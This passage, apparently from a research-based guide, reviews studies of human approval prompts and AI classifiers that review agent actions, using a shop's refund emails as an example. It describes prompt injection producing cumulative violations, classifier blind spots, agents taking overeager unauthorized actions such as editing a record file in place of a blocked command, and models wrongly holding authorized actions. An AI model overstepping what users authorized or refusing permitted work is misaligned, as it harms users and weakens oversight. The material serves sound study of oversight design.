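The values used there are $0.50 for asking (*c*), $5 saved by a correct action (*v*) and $60 lost by a wrong one (*L*). With these values, approval is never worthwhile if the owner catches less than about 11% of errors. The testers caught more than 11% at the start of a session, but less than that after 50 prompts.

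Anthropic also ran its classifier, a model that reviews commands in the user's place, on the same commands. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its rate did not fall in longer sessions. The company reports how often each side caught what the other missed, and the remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
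| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. If people like these had reviewed every command the classifier allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The company sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It doesn't say how often the testers or the classifier refused harmless commands, although a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The testers also risked nothing, because the code was not theirs. An owner whose own money is at stake would probably read more carefully, and she needs no technical knowledge to see that $400 is too much for a $38 kettle. But the dangerous command was meant to be obvious, and many mistakes in a customer email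 are not. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of what she would catch. The decline over a session is more relevant to her, because repetition can make people less attentive to emails as well as to commands.

### Approved prompts and rejected plans

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but concedes that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right. If 3% of the prompts deserved a refusal, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97%. The experiment is better evidence of inattention because everyone knew afterwards which command was dangerous.

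Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, 13 times the rate at which they reject prompts. They don't necessarily catch 13 times as many errors in plans, because they may reject a sensible plan when they prefer another approach. They are less likely to have a preference about a command that lists the files in a folder. Changing direction is also easier before the work has begun. Still, users who reject this many plans are evidently reading at least some of them, and an objection at that stage can change every later action.

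Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some time either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permissions bypassed. If a developer requires approval for every action, users may turn the prompts off and no longer be asked about the few actions that matter. For example, if the shop's gate interrupts the owner 40 times a day, she may have it removed, and the $400 refund will then go through without her approval.

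### Violations that build up over several steps

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains an injected instruction, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has allowed the sending function, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. The request breaks the user's instruction only because an earlier step put the raw rows in the file.

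A cumulative violation is a breach of the person's limits that shows only when somebody reads an action together with earlier steps. A local violation, such as sending a file to a competitor, is visible in the request itself. Two $45 refunds for the same order can form a cumulative violation. So can a courier claim, if the agent that writes it pastes the customer's whole email, including a remark about her illness, into claim.pdf. The owner sees a request to send claim.pdf to the courier's claims address, a kind of request she approves every week.

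Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), around four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes her original instruction word for word, so she doesn't have to remember it.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. It shows the function, file and recipient that trusted software recorded, and the system checks again if any of them change.
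3. Compose the consequence. One statement joins the action to the earlier steps that matter, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
4. Keep every claim checkable. Each statement links to the recorded steps behind it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

The screen shows the instruction and the consequence together, and the reviewer decides whether the action is a violation.

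### Four screens for the same decisions

To test the design, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. The first was a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action, and the second added the exact arguments. The third added the user's original instruction and a log of every step in order. The fourth, CCL, contained the same facts as the log, arranged by the four principles. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them violations, for a total of 960 decisions.

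| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| CCL | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals fell by about 31 percentage points between the first screen and the last. More than two thirds of that fall came from showing people the evidence at all. The rest is the difference between the log, with 39 unsafe approvals out of 120, and CCL, with 29 out of 120. After adjusting for the type and length of the task and for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that difference as a reduction of 7.9 points. The 95% interval, from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, includes no effect. They had not registered their analysis in advance and call it exploratory.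 Arranging the evidence may well help, but this study gives much stronger support for showing it than for any particular arrangement.

CCL saved about five seconds per decision compared with the log, though the interval for that difference only just excludes zero. It seemed to help least with the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain such a chain.

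More informative screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose two of the shop's 40 daily requests are bad and the owner performs like these volunteers. With CCL instead of the short description, she would stop about 0.6 more bad requests a day, but she would also wrongly refuse about 2.2 more good ones and spend 22 minutes deciding instead of 11. If each bad action costs her $60 and each minute costs $0.50, the switch saves her money as long as a wrong refusal costs less than about $14.

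That calculation uses error rates from an unusual setting, in which half the requests were violations. Even with the plainest prompt, the volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the rate in Anthropic's experiment. They spent about 20 minutes doing nothing but judging requests, whereas the testers were busy with code and met a single planted command. The owner's day is more like the testers', so she would probably refuse fewer good requests than the volunteers did and also catch fewer bad ones.

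### Keeping the history

The statement on a CCL screen is only as good as the record behind it. A separate monitor records the calls that the agent really makes and ignores the agent's own account of them. It also tracks where each file came from. If the agent reads files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ and then writes a new file *z*′, the monitor requires

𝓛(*z*′) ⊇ 𝓛(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ 𝓛(*z*ₖ),

where 𝓛(*z*) is the set of sources behind a file. The new file thus inherits the history of everything the agent used to write it, even if only part of the content ended up there. Before a consequential action, the monitor compares the likely effect with the user's instruction and returns one of three answers: allowed, violation, or unknown if the record is incomplete.

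Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 scripted points at which the next action would be a violation. It flagged 107, returned "unknown" for six and missed seven. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. At 120 matching points without a violation, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. The cases are variations on 24 templates, so they are less varied than the totals suggest.

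The monitor performed much worse when parts of it were removed. It caught only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations when it kept no record of earlier steps. When it had no access to the user's instruction, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alerts, because it could only look for actions that seem sensitive in general.

The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Two small, openly available models carried out unauthorized actions in 52 and 58 of 120 attacked runs, and in only 6 and 7 when the monitor blocked every violation and every unknown case. With this blocking, each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. But when part of the record was missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. The researchers suggest sending unknown cases to a person with a statement of what is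 missing, instead of blocking them silently.

A small shop can keep most of its history in the order record, including earlier refunds and replies and the origin of each attachment. The developer can add these to the approval screen with a database query, so the shop doesn't need to trace files through a dozen steps.

### Replies that doctors check before sending

The closest parallel to the shop's replies is in medicine. Patients write to their doctors through online portals, a model drafts a reply, and a clinician reads it before it is sent. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in such drafts and asked 20 primary care doctors to review them in a simulation. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that four of the 18 drafts contained a significant error: a misspelled drug name, outdated vaccination advice, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a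 child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four errors. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, which implies that at least a fifth edited a faulty draft but left the error in. A record that the owner edited a reply therefore doesn't prove that she checked it. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

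Five of the 20 doctors noticed the diabetic emergency. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses and omitted an urgent warning. To notice the omission, a doctor had to go back to the patient's message and think about it independently. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, also observes that catching an omission requires the reader to recognise something that isn't there. In the shop, a reply could apologise for the cracked lid and ignore the customer's remark that the kettle gave her an electric shock. The owner would have to read the email as well as the draft to see what was missing.

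The doctors in the simulation were answering fictitious patients, which may have made them less careful. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, probably a much higher share than in a working system. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, a better drafting model would make fewer errors, but the owner could be less likely to notice each one.

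Other studies found that people catch most errors. *For the record* cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors that common may keep readers alert. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one invented statement, about a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. All but the least experienced of six physicians removed it. One statement can't establish a catch rate, but the result is consistent with experience helping people catch plainly false claims.

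### Leaving a draft alone

Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a model's draft directly, and a third told the model what to change. Those who edited directly changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). One surgeon said he had left a draft unchanged that told patients to wait one week before washing their hair. He would have said two weeks, but the draft was "not completely wrong". Because he had already noticed the difference, a clearer display would not have changed his decision.

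When surgeons were given a draft to edit directly, they took an average of 28 seconds per answer, compared with 52 when they wrote the answer themselves. The drafts they changed took an average of 50 seconds, so nearly all of the time saved came from the drafts they left unchanged. The averages imply that those took about 21 seconds each, which is enough time to read a short paragraph once but hardly enough to look anything up.

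The reviewed drafts were nevertheless better than what the surgeons wrote themselves. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated as harmful 14 of the answers written from scratch, 7 of the directly edited ones and 5 of those revised by instruction. The answers written from scratch were also much shorter and left out more. Someone deciding whether to use drafts should compare the errors that pass review with the errors people make unaided. For the shop, this means counting mistakes in the owner's past replies as well as in the workflow's.

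When a draft needed work, telling the model what to change took the longest. Answers revised this way took 85 seconds on average, and each needed between two and three instructions. A shop's approval screen should therefore let the owner edit a sentence directly as well as reject the draft with a comment.

### What hospitals have measured in daily use

Field studies show how clinicians use drafts with real patients, but provide little evidence about the errors that get through. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft in 58% of cases. They kept a substantial part of it in fewer than half of those cases, and when they did, they typically kept most of the wording. With a draft, they wrote faster but spent longer reading first,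 so their total time was almost the same, at 153 seconds with a draft and 157 without.

The researchers conclude that the results imply safe use, but they measured how much of each draft clinicians kept, not whether that text was correct. A clinician may keep 86% of a draft because it is good or because she only skimmed it.

A larger study in New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, followed 75 staff, who used 19.4% of the drafts. According to NYU Stern, they handled more than 55,000 messages in ten months and took a median of 331 seconds when they used a draft and 355 when they didn't. Staff chose when to use a draft, so they may have picked the easier messages. The system also drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received one, which gave staff unnecessary text to review. A shop can avoid this by filtering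 out newsletters and simple thank-you notes before step 3.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. It found that in real pilots, hospital staff seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit them before sending. The surgeons, by contrast, left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. This may be because hospital staff could ignore a draft and start afresh, and had information about their own patients that the model might have lacked, whereas the surgeons were answering general questions from strangers. The shop's owner is closer to the surgeons in this respect, since most of her customers are strangers and she knows only what they ordered.

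### Confidence and the wrong evidence

People also misjudge how well they have checked. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that operates a web browser and shows a trace, a record of its steps and reasons. In the first, 12 people asked the agent, among other things, how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error was estimating the youth price when the agent could not find it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed.

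The second study tried three ways of summarising the trace. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% with a list of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between the designs, so the comparison is rough. Participants often explained that they had accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps can still contain a misread price, as when the shop's workflow finds the right order but quotes the price from the wrong line.

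For the third study, the researchers built a screen that listed requirements and assumptions and linked each to its place in the trace. Twelve new participants judged 48 answers with this screen and 48 with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary trace, although the interval for this effect includes no difference. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new screen and 73% with the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

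When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 4.8 with the new screen and 3.6 with the old one. The interval for this effect barely excludes zero, and the estimate is based on 11 mistakes with each screen. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside the requirements caused the higher confidence. The check marks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one. A shop's approval screen should show a check mark only for something that code has compared with the order record.

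*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a larger study of 36 people overseeing agents, found a similar problem. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some produced useful evidence and misread it. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied substantially. An owner could similarly proofread every reply for spelling and tone when the likely fault is that it answers the wrong order, and her confidence in a reply would be little evidence that it was right unless she had looked at the order.

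### What improves the odds

Fewer requests should help, judging by the fall from 17% to 5% during Anthropic's sessions. No study here randomly varied how many requests a person received, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But if half as many replies need approval, the owner can spend twice as long on each without spending more time overall.

She can also review plans instead of individual actions. Before the workflow starts, she can read its rules, its standard sentences and a few dozen sample replies when nobody is waiting. If she has a rule corrected at that stage, the change applies to every later email of that kind. Reviewing a plan doesn't reveal errors in carrying it out, as the aquarium prices show, so she still needs to approve actions above her limits individually.

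Approval requests should contain the exact content to be approved. For an email, that is everything the gate's hash covers, from the address to the attachments. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, adding only the tool call's arguments reduced unsafe approvals by about 12 points and made reviews take seven seconds longer, although the researchers report no uncertainty interval for this step. The request should also show the customer's message next to the draft reply, because a reviewer can't find an omission from the draft alone.

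The screen should show the relevant history too. For the kettle refund, it could look like this:

```text
Your rule:       Refund up to $50 for goods that arrived
                 damaged in the last 30 days.
Action:          Refund $52.00 to the card used for order 20418
Order record:    Kettle $38.00, delivery $14.00, arrived 9 days ago
Earlier refunds: none on this order, none to this customer
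Assumption:      "Refund" includes the delivery charge
Result:          The customer gets back everything she paid
```

Code can fill in every line, except perhaps the assumption, from the rule, the order record and the proposed call. The assumption is valuable because it names a choice the owner might have made differently. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues praised such lists and used some entries to find errors.

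None of this works if the reviewer lacks the time or power to act on what she sees. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) names four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over it, and intervention in time. It warns that people without these conditions risk becoming "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they could not have prevented. Suppose the owner assigns approvals to an employee who also serves customers and can't refuse a refund without asking the owner. The log would show the employee's name beside every payment, even though the employee would have had little chance to stop a wrong one.

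The owner can measure her catch rate by copying Anthropic's method. Once a day, the workflow adds a reply with a deliberate mistake to her queue, such as a wrong amount or an ignored question, and the gate blocks it even if she approves it. If she catches 20 of 25, her true rate for mistakes of that kind probably lies between about 61% and 91%. Knowing that the queue contains planted errors may also make her read more carefully, which would be a reason to keep planting them after the test.

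## Letting a second model approve in the person's place

The approval gate can send a request to a second model instead of the owner, and that model allows or blocks the action. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, such a model caught far more of them than the human testers did, and its catch rate didn't fall in longer sessions. But it has to infer what the owner wants from whatever text the gate passes on. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this kind of reviewer in their programming agents.

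### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's version is called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes what happens to each tool call:

1. Allow rules. Tools that only read or search run without a check, and so do actions that the user has allowed in advance. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let almost anything through, such as permission to run any Python script.
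2. Edits inside the project. The agent may change files in the project folder without a check, because the user can review and undo the changes with version control, software that keeps earlier versions.
3. Fast filter. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, goes to a classifier. A model gives a single yes or no, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it raises no objection, the action runs.
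4. Reasoned check. If the filter objects, the model receives the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides.
5. Block and continue. The agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction to find a safer way, without working around the block.
6. Return to a person. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. If it is running unattended, it ends the session.

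The classifier compares the action with more than 20 block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, then with what the user has authorized. The block rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security and changing things that belong to other people. Under the classifier's instructions, anything the agent chose on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than permission. Anthropic has since added "hard denies", actions that the classifier should never approve. They include sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

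The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved the action. It also withholds tool results because they may contain injected instructions. A separate program scans those results for such instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

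Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs for the classifier. It did worse on a set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it let the fewest dangerous actions through but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The classifier in the chosen design doesn't see tool results, so if the agent cancels job "abc123" and the user never named it, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made it up.

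An approver built this way for the shop would receive the owner's rules and the request to send an email, but not the customer's message or the drafting model's reasons. If the customer wrote that the accounts department had approved $400, that claim could not reach the approver directly. But the approver also couldn't check whether the reply answered the customer's question. The judge at step 4 can, because it reads the customer's message, so the two models would check for different faults.

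Delegation needs its own check because the main agent's instruction to a sub-agent takes the place of the user's message, which can make everything the sub-agent does look authorized. Claude Code therefore runs the classifier on the instruction before the sub-agent starts. The classifier also reviews the sub-agent's actions after it finishes, but this review only adds a warning for the main agent.

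### Errors, and the usual miss

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the full process wrongly held 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees. It also wrongly allowed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted while trying to help.

The fast filter alone would have held 8.5% of the harmless actions and allowed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the reasoned check cuts wrong holds to about 0.4% of the harmless actions, but it also releases some actions that the filter had rightly stopped. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because interruptions add up over a session. Even at 0.4%, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong hold.

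The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. Those may also be harder for the classifier to detect.

Letting the agent continue after a block gives it further attempts. If it proposed three unauthorized actions in a row, and the classifier missed each with an independent probability of 17%, the chance that at least one got through would be

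1 − 0.83^3 ≈ 0.43.

An agent that looks for a safer way, as instructed, would do much better, and the classifier would probably block the same action again for the same reason. The figure still shows why attempts need a limit.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a related remark as consent. For example, a user says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier lets the agent overwrite the project's shared history, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the classifier treated a single earlier approval of a similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

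The shop's owner might write "please sort this customer out" above a complaint. An agent could read that as permission for a $38 refund, a free replacement or a $100 voucher. Whichever the agent chose, a reviewer looking for evidence of consent would find it in the same sentence.

### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as a research preview on 24 March, and Anthropic opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), sessions on every plan now start in auto mode by default, and a project's settings file can't turn it on for someone who opens the project.

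To support the August decision, Anthropic compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how much harm it involved and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

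The result fits the experiment with planted commands, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, for instance because those sessions ran longer, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall even if auto mode prevented nothing. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions in either group. Outside testers have also attacked auto mode, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen it.

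On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The August measurements apply only to Claude Code. Programmers can undo many mistakes with version control, and much of the harm in their work is harm that nobody would want, such as a deleted database. Neither is true of an email, so the measured rates may not carry over to apps people use for correspondence. Even for programming, Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

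### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands. It must ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as reach the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends these requests to a second Codex agent instead of the user, without changing the sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* adds that the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, as well as high-risk ones that the user has sufficiently authorized.

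This reviewer receives more information than the one in auto mode. It reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, although it seldom does. With this information, it can find out whether a job belongs to the user who asked to cancel it. But it is also exposed to injected text in the tool results and to the agent's own account of what it is doing, both of which Anthropic chose to withhold from the auto mode reviewer.

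After 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, Codex interrupts the agent's turn. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer then checks the action again with the user's approval as context, but can still deny it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI:

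| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, all 720 requests to leave the sandbox would have interrupted somebody. The sandbox prevents most interruptions, though, because 93% of the actions never needed a decision. OpenAI advises users who see too many reviews to adjust the sandbox first, rather than teach the reviewer to approve more. The shop can't reduce reviews this way, because an email to a customer always leaves the shop, so all 40 replies a day would go to the reviewer.

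In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review approved 99.1% of the real requests that users had approved, and denied 90.3% of a set of invented overeager actions. The first figure measures only agreement with users. Trębacz and colleagues list users who approve commands without fully understanding them among the problems Auto-review is meant to solve, so some of the 0.9% it denied may have been correct refusals. They also warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

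### When the request is ambiguous

An independent test of auto mode produced far worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests for four kinds of software maintenance: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The benchmark deliberately places authorized and unauthorized targets close together. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system where other people's jobs have similar names. Fixed rules determined which targets each request covered.

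The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81.0%. It also held 22 of the 111 authorized actions, or 19.8%.

| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions held |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that the classifier examined | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits that it did not examine | 100% | 0% |

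The last row follows from auto mode's design, which allows edits inside the project without a check. In the test environment, files in the project folder recorded which jobs and stored objects existed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it edited the record instead. Ji and colleagues don't regard this as evasion, because the agent used the tool it had. If a shop kept its orders in such a file, an agent could likewise mark an order as refunded without calling the refund function.

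The classifier did badly even on the actions it examined. According to Anthropic's description of auto mode, it should block the agent from picking the closest match when a user says, for example, "cancel my job". In the test's job-cancellation tasks, auto mode allowed 17 of 32 unauthorized actions. When a live or shared system was at stake, the share of unauthorized actions it allowed fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but the share of authorized actions it held rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely with auto mode and 38 with no approvals.

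These results date from April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. A Claude model decided whether each action was authorized, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 actions. Ji and colleagues say their rates can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary use.

### When the evidence has settled the matter

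In *SteerBench-Work*, Serdar and Mertayak (2026) found the opposite problem. Their benchmark has 106 scenarios, each describing a commit point. A model receives the user's request, the proposed action and the available evidence, such as policies, signatures and audit records, and decides whether to proceed or hold. The researchers labelled 56 scenarios "proceed" and 50 "hold". They tested 30 conditions, each a model at one level of reasoning effort, five times on every scenario and took the majority answer.

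The models wrongly held 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded (471 cases) and wrongly allowed 1.0% of those that should have waited (15 cases).

Some scenarios retell public failures, including the Air Canada chatbot's promise. Others keep the outline of a failure but reverse the evidence so that it supports the action. In one retold failure, an agent proposes sending debt notices to 12,400 benefit recipients, and a legal review in the record calls the calculation unlawful. The models held the notices in all 30 conditions. In the reversed version, the agent proposes sending a single notice, and signed checks confirm that the law allows it, that the records meet the legal test and that the agency followed due process. The models still held the notice in 24 of the 30 conditions. Overall, they were right on 98.5% of the retold failures and 63.8% of the reversed ones.

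Neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably improved accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the best average accuracy when it reasoned as little as possible, with 14.3% wrong holds and no wrong allows. At high effort, its wrong holds rose to 30.4%. For GPT-5.4-nano, more reasoning reduced wrong holds from 80.4% to 44.6%. A shop would therefore have to test candidate approvers on its own requests rather than pick the most capable model.

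Some of the labels are open to dispute. When three other people labelled the scenarios, their majority matched the researchers' labels 87.7% of the time. Scoring by that majority would raise wrong holds to 41.1%, reduce wrong allows to 0.36%, and shrink the difference between the retold and reversed failures to about four percentage points. In 17 scenarios, the test software had attached a risk flag because it found words such as "score" in the text. Without those scenarios, wrong holds fall to 19.4%. Neither change alters the direction of the result, but both change the rate of wrong holds.

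The models' instructions may also have encouraged caution, because they said to ask when an action was materially risky and listed "external" and "costly" among the signs of risk. A model that held back an authorized notice to somebody outside the organisation was arguably following its instructions. Serdar and Mertayak used the same instructions throughout and didn't measure the effect of rewording them. They also didn't control for whether the actions that should proceed were harder to judge than those that should wait.

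Wrong holds would be less common for most of the shop's replies, because they don't resemble a scandal. On 28 control scenarios with no such conflict, the models were right at least 99.5% of the time. A wrong hold is more likely when an action is unusual but properly authorized, such as a $400 refund that the owner has already approved in writing.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Reviewer and material | Wrong allows | Wrong holds |
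|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | auto mode, real coding work | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Trębacz and colleagues | Auto-review, invented overeager actions and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | auto mode, ambiguous requests | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Serdar and Mertayak | 30 model conditions, evidence supplied | 1.0% of 1,500 | 28.1% of 1,677 |

AmPermBench and SteerBench-Work both found many wrong holds, but the rate of wrong allows was 81.0% in AmPermBench and 1.0% in SteerBench-Work. The main reason for the difference is the information available to the reviewer. In SteerBench-Work, the model has enough evidence to determine whether the action is authorized. In AmPermBench, the request leaves the target unclear, and auto mode withholds the tool results that might show whose job it is. Serdar and Mertayak point out that holding an authorized action may be right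 when the authorization is ambiguous, so they do not compare the two rates of wrong holds.

Some of the dangers are also easier to recognise than others. A mass mailing that a legal review has called unlawful is obviously alarming, but cancelling job 4819 instead of job 4812 looks routine unless it is compared with the user's request. AmPermBench also tested a whole product, including the edits that its classifier never examined, whereas SteerBench-Work tested single decisions based on a written description.

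Shared errors may also have contributed. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had named as the basis of the classifier. A model that takes "the stale jobs" to include a colleague's job may accept the same reading when it reviews the cancellation. Neither study tested this, but Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors gives reason to expect it.

In the shop, the request "refund her order" when the customer has two orders resembles the cases in AmPermBench, and a second model might well approve the wrong refund. A large refund with the owner's written approval attached resembles the cases in SteerBench-Work, and the second model might hold it anyway. Code can handle both by counting the matching orders and checking for a valid approval from the owner, so the second model would decide only the cases that code can't.

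### Whether only the person can supply intent

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue against giving a model the final decision in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. They surveyed 59 papers, 26 security plugins and 21 deployed agent systems as of April 2026. All 21 systems kept people involved in security decisions. Fifteen asked for approval while the agent ran, 16 let people set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 let them write rules. They found none that used intent anchoring, in which software checks each action against the user's original request.

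They give five reasons for keeping the person as the approver. Requests are too imprecise to serve as a standard for judging actions. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so no model can recover it from the text. Text that manipulates the agent can also manipulate a model that guards it. A rule the user writes, such as one limiting an agent to a single folder, states her intent directly, so no model has to infer it. Finally, companies had independently converged on human control.

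The last reason is already outdated. Auto mode is now the default in most Claude apps, so Wang and colleagues can no longer point to an industry that relies on people for every such decision. Auto mode was already available as a preview when the survey closed, and OpenAI released Auto-review in the same month. Claude Code and Codex are both among the 21 systems. Auto mode compares tool calls with the user's messages, which is close to intent anchoring, so the count of zero depends partly on how one classifies auto mode. Wide use doesn't show that the classifiers are accurate, since companies also adopt them because users dislike being interrupted.

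The claim about missing information is harder to rebut, and Anthropic's own findings support it. The classifier usually detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. Wang and colleagues expect better models to make fewer errors but still make this one, because even a stronger model has no access to a preference that nobody has stated.

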